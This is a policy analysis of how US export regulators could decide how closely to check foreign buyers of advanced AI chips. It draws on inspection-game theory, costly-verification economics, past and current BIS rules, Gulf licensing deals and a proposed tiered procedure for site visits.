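BIS now makes about one pre-license visit for every 560 applications. If it chose which applicants to visit at random and caught 70 percent of the diverters it visited, the penalty would have to be about 800 times the gain to deter anyone. A company ordering thousands of AI chips faces a much higher chance of a visit, but deterrence depends on what the company believes that chance is.

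False alarms weaken deterrence because they make staying honest less attractive. Suppose inspections wrongly fail 30 percent of honest companies, and each company failed this way loses 60. With the original gain and penalty, BIS would have to inspect about 57 percent of companies instead of 48. An officer who treats every scratched label as suspicious could catch more diverters, but would also fail more honest companies. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who can credibly announce a standard does best with the least strict one that still deters violations.

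### Random visits and public commitments

Inspection games, the branch of game theory that deals with such problems, grew out of arms control work in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. A central difficulty is that each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If every company is honest, BIS's inspections look like a waste of money, but stopping them would make diversion attractive again.

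Ticket checks on public transport show how checking and cheating can reach a balance. In the model Avenhaus uses for Munich, the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, inspectors should check 5 percent. If each check costs 1.20, about 2 percent of passengers will still travel without a ticket, because with fewer fare dodgers the fines wouldn't cover the cost of checking, and with more it would pay to check more often.

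Munich checked fares at close to the rate calculated from the model, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't purely random, because regular fare dodgers learned to recognize the inspectors. Companies that buy controlled goods can anticipate checks more easily, since most of them get a letter before the officer arrives.

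The fines were also a poor measure of success. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and the inspectors would collect nothing. Similarly, if BIS officers found no diversion in a year, their visits may have deterred everyone, or the diverters may have fooled them.

An inspector can do better by publicly committing to a policy, which game theorists call inspector leadership. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyzes an inspector with a limited number of visits over a period. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as some visits remain. Without that commitment, it would sometimes risk a violation. BIS could announce that it will visit, say, half of all foreign data centers that buy more than 1,000 chips, choose them by lottery and publish the number of visits afterward. It should keep the names secret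 and leave every company some chance of a second visit. Otherwise, a company visited in March could safely divert its chips in April.

### Which claims to verify

Economists have studied a similar problem in lending. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that knows how much its project earned and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. If the firm could pay less just by reporting a bad year, it would always report one. Townsend shows that if the contract must state in advance exactly which reports lead to an audit, the best contract resembles an ordinary bond. The firm pays a fixed amount, and the investor audits it only if it says it can't pay.

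The investor in this arrangement audits only the reports that would save the firm money. BIS could likewise concentrate on claims that would benefit the applicant. A company might falsely claim that its ultimate parent is American to avoid a license requirement, but it has little reason to falsely say that it rents most of its chips to a Chinese developer. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, a 2019 paper, finds that the best scheme for group decisions verifies claims only as often as needed to make lying unprofitable.

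Townsend also shows that random audits can be better than a fixed rule, because an audit that is likely enough keeps the firm honest at a lower average cost. The investor still has to carry out the audits, but is tempted to save the money once the firm has told the truth. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) describes a solution by the economist Peter Jost, in which the party that orders inspections either carries one out or pays its cost to the other party, so skipping an inspection saves nothing. BIS could achieve much the same effect with a fund that it may spend only on inspections.

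In Townsend's model, an audit always reveals the truth, but a BIS visit can miss diversion, so BIS would need more visits or higher penalties than the model implies. If visits miss the most careful diverters every time, more visits of the same kind won't deter those companies.

### Why the real figures are uncertain

The best-known American figures on failed checks come from Blue Lantern, the State Department's program for monitoring exports of weapons and other defense goods. The department closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and rated 27 percent of them unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. About 6 percent of BIS's checks related to Russia and Belarus were unfavorable.

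The two agencies rate uncooperative companies differently. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavorable Blue Lantern rating, but BIS would normally rate such a company as unverified. BIS told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that almost 20 percent of its Russia-related checks were either unfavorable or unverified, and offered this as proof that the checks worked. The figure shows that officers found companies they couldn't vouch for, but not how many of those companies were diverting goods.

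Neither agency chooses its checks at random. Blue Lantern concentrates on unfamiliar companies, sensitive technology and unusual shipping patterns, according to National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report FY2020 End Use Monitoring Defense Articles and Defense Services*. The State Department also uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks. If the department targeted its checks well, the failure rate among all its applicants would be much lower than 27 percent.

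Regional rates change too much from year to year to be a reliable guide. In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable rate rose from 16.7 percent in fiscal 2024 to 50 percent in 2025, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40 percent to 10 percent. South and Central Asia accounted for only about 16 of the checks the department began in 2025, so a few cases can change its rate substantially.

A failure rate would still be hard to interpret if the checks were random, because it mixes diverters whom officers caught with honest companies that failed by mistake:

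failure rate = p × d + (1 − p) × a

Suppose 6 percent of visited companies fail. If visits catch 70 percent of diverters and wrongly fail 3 percent of honest companies, about 4.5 percent of the visited companies were diverters. If visits catch only 20 percent of diverters and still wrongly fail 3 percent of honest companies, the share was about 18 percent. If visits wrongly fail 6 percent of honest companies, there may have been no diverters.

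To narrow this range, BIS would have to know how many diverters it misses, but its files record those companies as favorable. Counts of chips from other sources help only a little. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and nearly 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, but many of those may belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into.

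BIS could get better numbers by using some of its visits on randomly chosen applicants. Even then, five failures in 100 visits would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 2 to 11 percent. To measure detection, BIS could pay a cooperative data center to hide replicas among its real servers, then count how many the officers found. This test would probably overstate how well officers detect replicas, because its designers would have less time and money than a real smuggler.

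### Very large harm, unknown probability

The harm from a diversion is at least as uncertain as its probability. Four thousand chips might train a shopping assistant, or they might help a military laboratory design weapons. Every decision BIS makes implies a price for that harm, though an official may reasonably object to pricing help with weapons design. With the invented costs above, if BIS approved the Malaysian applicant on documents alone, despite a 3.2 percent chance of diversion, it would be treating the harm as less than $72 million.

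BIS can use the rule without knowing the exact probability. It can calculate the range in which a visit makes sense and ask whether the true figure is likely to fall inside it. Below the range, a visit costs more than the harm it prevents. Above it, BIS should refuse the license without a visit, because too many diverters would pass. The following ranges assume the better visit and the same invented costs.

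| Harm from diversion | Approve without a visit if the chance of diversion is below | Refuse without a visit if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.3% | 37% |
| $1 billion | 0.24% | 5.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.024% | 0.61% |

If diversion would cause $1 billion in harm, BIS could be wrong about the probability by a factor of 20 and still be right to visit. At $10 billion, a visit makes sense even if the chance of diversion is only one in 4,000. But at that level of harm, the Malaysian applicant's 3.2 percent is well above the upper limit. Passing the visit would lower its chance of diversion to 1.0 percent, leaving about $100 million of expected harm for a sale worth $20 million.

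To justify approving the applicant at that level of harm, a visit would have to catch about 95 percent of the remaining diverters. No regulator has shown that its data center visits catch that many. BIS could try to reach that rate by adding checks that fail for different reasons, such as verifying chip identities, taking power readings and requiring the return of randomly chosen chips at short notice.

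Starting with a trial installation of 400 chips would limit the possible loss, but it would also shrink the benefit of the sale. If both fell to a tenth, the balance between them would hardly change and BIS should still refuse. The trial would make more sense if 400 chips were much less than a tenth as dangerous as 4,000. That is plausible when the main worry is training very large models, which requires many chips working together.

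## Rules that match the depth of checking to the risk

BIS can't estimate probabilities and harms from scratch for every license application, so it needs rules that tie closer checking to facts it can establish quickly, such as the size of an order or the buyer's country. Three American schemes since 2024 have used quite different facts.

### Three American schemes

In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program. BIS would examine an operator once and, if approved, the operator could receive repeated shipments without a separate license for each. BIS asked applicants for their current and potential customers, any dealings with blacklisted organizations, the network design and a plan showing how much computing each type of use would need. The Defense, Energy and State departments took part in the review, and BIS considered whether the operator agreed to on-site reviews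 by US officials.

One thorough examination could cover years of shipments, but a company can change after it passes. Approved operators had to report every six months on their chips, their customers and how they were using the computing power. An operator that diverted chips in January might not have to account for them until July, and it would write that report itself. On-site reviews could have caught the diversion, but BIS planned them only "as necessary".

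In January 2025 BIS split the program in two. Companies from the United States and certain allies could get one approval for data centers in most of the world, while other companies could get approval for particular places and amounts. According to Mondaq, companies with the broader approval had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries. This limited how many chips they could lose elsewhere, even if the checks were poor. BIS ended both versions in November 2026.

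In March 2026, Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a draft rule whose requirements depended mainly on the number of chips. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license, unless the exporter monitored them and the buyer ran software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster. Companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the United States. Installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits from US export control officials. For larger exports, the United States might demand security guarantees or investment in American data centers.

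Accounts of the draft differ on when visits would begin. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes possible inspections for medium-sized installations, starting just above 1,000 chips. The draft counted chips in Nvidia GB300s, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026). If a GB300 has the same TPP as a B300, 1,000 of them equal about 3,400 H200s, so the Malaysian applicant, which wants 4,000 H200s, would face a possible visit on the Tom's Hardware account. The Reuters account suggests that visits would begin only above 100,000 GB300s, which would be about 85 times as powerful as the applicant's installation.

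The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies. Freifeld, also of Reuters, quotes a US official saying it "was always a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on other new rules.

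The November 2026 rule combines criteria for ownership, location and computing power. For applications involving Malaysia or the other four newly covered countries, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. According to National Law Review, exporters must report monthly on exempt sales to American-owned buyers in these countries, identifying the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type, quantity and TPP of the chips. National Law Review's list doesn't include serial numbers, which an officer would need to check whether the chips in a building are the ones in the report.

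BIS has not explained what it will consider when an application concerns a data center with restricted customers. Legal 500 adds that nobody knows what will happen to operators that apply for a license but don't receive one within the 90-day transition period.

| | 2024 approval program | March 2026 draft | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to closer checking | An operator asks for approved status | The number of chips | Customers' ownership, the destination and computing power |
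| Visits | Operators agree to them in advance | Possible for larger installations | BIS can use its ordinary end-use checks |
| Host government's role | Gives assurances | Gives assurances for larger orders | BIS considers its controls and cooperation |
| Checks after delivery | Operator reports every six months | Exporter monitors small installations exempt from licensing | A prohibited change of use needs a license |
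| Status | Ended in November 2026 | Withdrawn in March 2026 | In force |

### How companies can avoid each trigger

An order's size is easy to measure, but a buyer can split it. Two Malaysian companies with the same hidden owner could each order 2,000 H200s and stay below the draft's 1,000-GB300 threshold. The software condition would have helped, because chips that can't work together are much less useful for training large models. But a smuggler with physical control of the chips might be able to remove the software.

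Annual limits prevent some splitting of orders. An exemption in the January 2025 rule let each recipient have up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, regardless of the number of shipments. A company couldn't get more by using several sellers, but its owner could get more by setting up several companies. To catch this, BIS would have to add together orders from companies that share an owner, a source of payment or a delivery address. It can do that in Malaysia, where the orders need licenses, but in Japan, where many don't, it would first need something like the monthly reports.

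A country rule is harder to avoid, but it treats every company in the country alike. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier market in which local operators need licenses while American cloud companies are exempt. An honest Singapore operator can't change its government's enforcement record. Smugglers can move to a country that isn't on the list, and although the Commerce Secretary can add countries, as A&O Shearman notes, the smugglers may have moved again by then.

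The country still matters, but only because it affects whether inspectors can get in and whether local authorities will act on what they find. A regulator could ask about access and enforcement directly instead of treating a whole country as suspicious.

Ownership records are more useful for refusing applicants than for clearing them. If a registry shows that an applicant's parent is a Chinese company, BIS can usually rely on that record, since few companies would invent a fact that loses them a license. A registry that shows only Malaysian owners is weaker evidence because control can be hidden, so BIS should still carry out other checks when the shareholders look acceptable. BIS should be just as cautious when the parent is American, because the manager of its data center in Johor could also be corrupt.

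A good track record is useful evidence, but new companies have none, so a rule that requires one favors large established operators. Diverters can also buy an old company or behave well until a large enough shipment arrives. The most convincing record would be one showing that BIS or another inspector had found the buyer's earlier chips in place and running, because a buyer can't acquire that record just by waiting.

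None of the three schemes made the depth of checking depend mainly on how easily someone could withdraw access. Such a rule would let a new company start by renting chips, where a mistake costs less, and earn the right to own them. But rented access is only as reversible as the operator and regulator are quick:

computing obtained before cutoff = computing speed × (time to notice + time to act)

A customer that rented 12 million TPP of H200s and used them at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 30 days. In the 17 months between BIS's visit to Megaspeed and Megaspeed's blacklisting, the customer would perform about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the level at which the EU generally applies its stricter duties to AI developers. A regulator should therefore treat rented access as easy to withdraw only if someone checks the customer often and can close the account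 within days.

### The Gulf agreements

The United States has relied more heavily on partner governments in the Gulf. In November 2025 it authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about 30 times the computing power the Malaysian applicant wants. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It also says BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies, so some details may have been unsettled at the time.

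The department did not publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argued that it should, because chipmakers and data center operators would invest more confidently if they knew the standard. Outsiders could also see whether the conditions include visits and location checks or only reports. Publishing the standard might help someone planning to divert chips prepare, but BIS could still keep secret the dates of visits and which servers will be checked.

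In July 2026 BIS let certain organizations in the UAE receive advanced chips without a license. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists the UAE government, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The recipient and all end users must be on the approved list. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. That leaves little time for a thorough site visit unless inspectors are already nearby.

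BIS has an officer in the UAE, and the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) says the agency works closely with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling networks. But BIS did not extend the UAE government's approval to state-owned companies or government contractors, and it still wants to approve companies by name. This distinction is sensible because a government can be sincere about export controls and still fail to notice what one of its contractors is doing.

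The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless the companies "become U.S. companies" by then, a phrase that Morgan Lewis notes the rule doesn't define. An expiry date is useful because it lets BIS stop license-free deliveries without proving wrongdoing. But the companies could avoid the expiry by changing their corporate nationality, which wouldn't show whether the chips are still in Abu Dhabi. A better condition for renewal would be a successful count of the chips and a review of who had used them.

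Tom's Hardware reports that recent licenses required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. These investments give the UAE something to lose if it breaks its promises, but they provide no information about the chips. They might also make American officials reluctant to punish a country whose money they want.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the model for other strategic partners. Approval under the rule doesn't override other export rules, which provides some protection against misuse. For example, if G42 rented more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, the November rule's license requirement would still apply.

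### Using another government's inspectors

BIS has too few officers to visit every large buyer itself. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). If two officers spent two days at each, the visits would take them about a full working year (468 officer-days), before travel and follow-up. Many of those data centers have no advanced AI chips, but the same officers also have to cover other countries.

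Malaysian inspectors could do part of this work. They know the language and the local companies, and they could arrive with less warning. Their government can also act on what they find. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's Investment, Trade and Industry Ministry had data center operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. This kind of help makes withdrawing access much more practical.

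But the Malaysian government also has reasons to be lenient. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of approved investment in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026. The trade ministry, which introduced extra controls on shipments of American AI chips in 2025, notified the operators through the country's investment agency. Officials whose job is to attract data centers shouldn't also decide whether the centers pass inspection. A customs agency or an independent regulator would be a better choice.

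The inspectors would also lack some of the information they need. In late November the ministry didn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose these details, and most were bound by confidentiality agreements. An analyst quoted in the article suggests a secure reporting system that would identify affected data centers without exposing commercial secrets. Without one, Malaysian inspectors could count servers but couldn't check the users against an official list.

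Before accepting foreign inspectors' visits in place of its own, BIS should assess the inspecting agency, as the FDA did with European drug regulators. BIS should also choose the servers to be inspected, receive the original photographs and chip readings, and repeat a random fifth of the visits. If Malaysian inspectors wrongly passed ten diverters among 100 sites, repeat visits to 20 random sites would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one diverter. With only three diverters, the chance would be about even. A repeat visit would catch a diverter only if BIS recognized the diversion.

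Foreign governments will expect help in return. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly in the Supermicro case. BIS will struggle to get prompt reports from other countries' inspectors if Washington doesn't answer their questions.

### Releasing chips in stages

Staged deliveries give an applicant a reason to pass each check. The Malaysian applicant might receive 400 chips first, then 1,200 and finally 2,400. After the first delivery, it would have 400 chips and expect 3,600 more. After the second, it would have 1,600 and expect 2,400 more. If BIS discovered a diversion at either point and stopped deliveries, the company would miss out on more chips than it had diverted.

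BIS could keep some influence after the last delivery by making future purchases depend on the company's record. This works best with an operator that expects to need newer chips in two or three years, and hardly at all with a front company that plans to close after one large shipment. BIS would therefore still need ownership checks and visits alongside staged deliveries.

A new developer could also move through different kinds of access, starting with a model hosted by its maker, then renting chips and later buying its own. At each step, the regulator would learn more about the developer before allowing access that is harder to revoke. Model weights should come last, because nobody can take them back once they are shared.

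### A procedure based on reversibility and size

The following procedure draws on the three schemes and the evidence about each method of checking. No government has adopted it, and its thresholds are illustrative. It considers first whether anyone can withdraw the access, then how much computing power is at stake. The computing totals cover 12 months and include orders from related companies.

| Level of checking | When it applies |
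|---|---|
| Documents are enough | The applicant wants to own up to 1 million TPP, about 63 H200s, rent up to 12 million, or use a hosted model that isn't restricted. Its owners are clear and its records agree |
| Add remote checks | It wants to own between 1 million and 12 million TPP, rent more than 12 million, or use a restricted hosted model |
| Visit first | It wants to own more than 12 million TPP or receive restricted model weights, or its documents contain a contradiction that outside records can't resolve |
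| Refuse | Nobody can establish who controls it, inspectors can't enter a site they need to see, or the harm expected after the best available check still exceeds the benefit |

The 12 million threshold comes from the November rule. If a smuggler diverted a smaller shipment, a restricted company would gain no more computing power than it could already rent without a license. Owning the chips would still be more useful to that company than renting them, because no operator could switch them off, so the procedure adds remote checks well below the threshold.

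With the invented costs used earlier, a good visit was worthwhile for orders of more than about 70 chips. BIS couldn't visit that many buyers, so it would have to rely on location checks for most orders between 63 and about 750 H200s. For a restricted hosted model, the developer would monitor accounts instead.

A warning sign, such as an unexplained loan from a Chinese company, would move an applicant up one level of checking. A verified record could move the applicant down one level for a repeat order of the same size, but not for a much larger one. The applicant's country would matter only if it affected inspectors' access, the reliability of public records or the chance that local authorities would enforce a license condition.

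If a developer can't show that its own building is secure, BIS could refuse to let it own the hardware but still let it rent computing power from an operator that has passed a visit. But if nobody can establish who controls the developer, BIS should refuse rental too, because renting would leave that main question unanswered.

Some changes should lead to a new check even if the applicant passed recently.

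| Event | New check |
|---|---|
| A new owner, or a lender that gains power over the company | Trace control again and read the loan agreement |
| Replacement of H200s with B300s, which have more than three times the TPP | Recalculate each customer's computing power and visit if a threshold is crossed |
| Chips that miss two scheduled replies | Call the operator, then visit at short notice |
| A customer that takes more than a quarter of the chips | Identify its owners and the clients it works for |
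| A move to a new building or landlord | Check the building and record each chip's identity there |
| The blacklisting of a supplier, customer or related company | Suspend new deliveries and compare sales records with the chips in place |

The missed-reply rule should allow for hardware faults. A single chip that stops replying has probably broken, but if 200 stop on the same night, the operator should have to explain why within a day or two.

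### The procedure applied to two buyers

The Malaysian applicant's 4,000 chips far exceed 12 million TPP, so BIS would have to visit before delivery. It would first trace the owners and compare the applicant's electricity contract, customer list and bank records. If one shareholder were an investment fund that refused to name its investors, BIS would need other evidence that the fund had no power over the company. Without that evidence, BIS should stop the application before the visit.

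If the ownership were clear, an American officer and a Malaysian inspector would visit the empty hall together. They would check the power and cooling, question the managers separately and find out who controlled the administrator accounts. Knowing who controlled those accounts would be especially important if the applicant leased space from a colocation operator, which provides the building and power but may not know who uses the servers. BIS would need answers from whoever could create and close customer accounts.

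BIS could then release the first 400 chips. Inspectors would return once the chips were running, and BIS would approve the other batches only if the chips replied on time and the customer records matched how they were being used. But if BIS thought diversion could cause $10 billion of harm, it should probably still refuse the sale.

Suppose a research group at a Thai university wants 32 H200s, in four servers, to study protein structures. Together the chips have about 0.5 million TPP, or 4 percent of the November threshold. The sale needs a license because Thailand is one of the five countries, but documents should usually be enough. A reviewer could call the university through its published number, confirm the budget and delivery address, and check for joint work with restricted military laboratories.

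A $50,000 visit would add about 4 percent to the price of four $300,000 servers, compared with 0.03 percent for the Malaysian applicant. The group might not have needed a license under the withdrawn draft, but the draft's ban on linking chips could have prevented the researchers from using all four servers for one large calculation. They could rent 32 chips instead if they needed them for only a few months.

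The documents would no longer be enough if 50 supposedly separate laboratories each ordered 32 chips through the same freight company. Together they would have 1,600 chips, more than twice the number that leads to a visit. BIS could see the pattern only if all the sellers reported their orders to it and someone compared them.

### The dispute over how much to check

The Middle East Institute argues that regulatory delay is expensive because better chips soon replace today's advanced ones. For a $150 million order that loses a quarter of its value each year, a two-week delay costs about $1.4 million. This is a good argument against slow decisions but a weaker one against site visits, because BIS could inspect the building while the owner was still installing the cooling equipment, and it could set a deadline for its decision. If BIS missed the deadline because no officer was available, the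 delay would be due to its staffing.

Host governments and foreign companies may object more strongly to American officials examining their data centers. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that routine inspections under the March draft would have challenged host countries' judicial sovereignty and data security, and turned data centers into something like American enclaves. An operator might have to name its customers to get chips, and could lose their trust by doing so. Some of the powers the article describes are inferences about an unpublished draft, but the conflict over customer data is real.

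Joint visits would partly answer this objection, since the host government would control entry and its inspectors could keep customer files in the country. The inspectors could send BIS only the facts relevant to the license, with enough evidence to check them. A host government could still refuse a visit, and BIS could then refuse to license the chips. That may seem unfair to a small country with no other supplier, but its consent to a visit doesn't make the chips easier to recover later.

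Checks could also become a bargaining tool. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration security official, told Alper and Nellis that the March draft could help prevent diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered its worldwide license requirements too broad and feared that the administration would use them as leverage over allies. Publishing the standard would make this harder, because an applicant that passed could point to the rule if officials still demanded an investment.

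Supporters of strict controls have the stronger case when the order is large. Fudan University cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argues that BIS has difficulty verifying where chips go and how they are used once they reach a competitor. Conditions that nobody can check offer little protection, so the procedure requires a visit before a large sale and rules out some sales altogether.

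This doesn't mean every buyer needs a visit. Officers busy visiting university laboratories would have less time for companies ordering thousands of chips, and officers in a hurry are easier to fool with a staged site. Small orders can add up, but BIS would be more likely to discover that by comparing sales reports than by visiting each laboratory once.

Some critics object to the sales themselves. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security warned that exporting all the chips newly eligible for China under the January 2026 policy could narrow the American lead in AI. Those exports would be legal. An inspection could confirm that the chips were where the buyers said, but the government would still have to decide how much computing power it wanted China to have.
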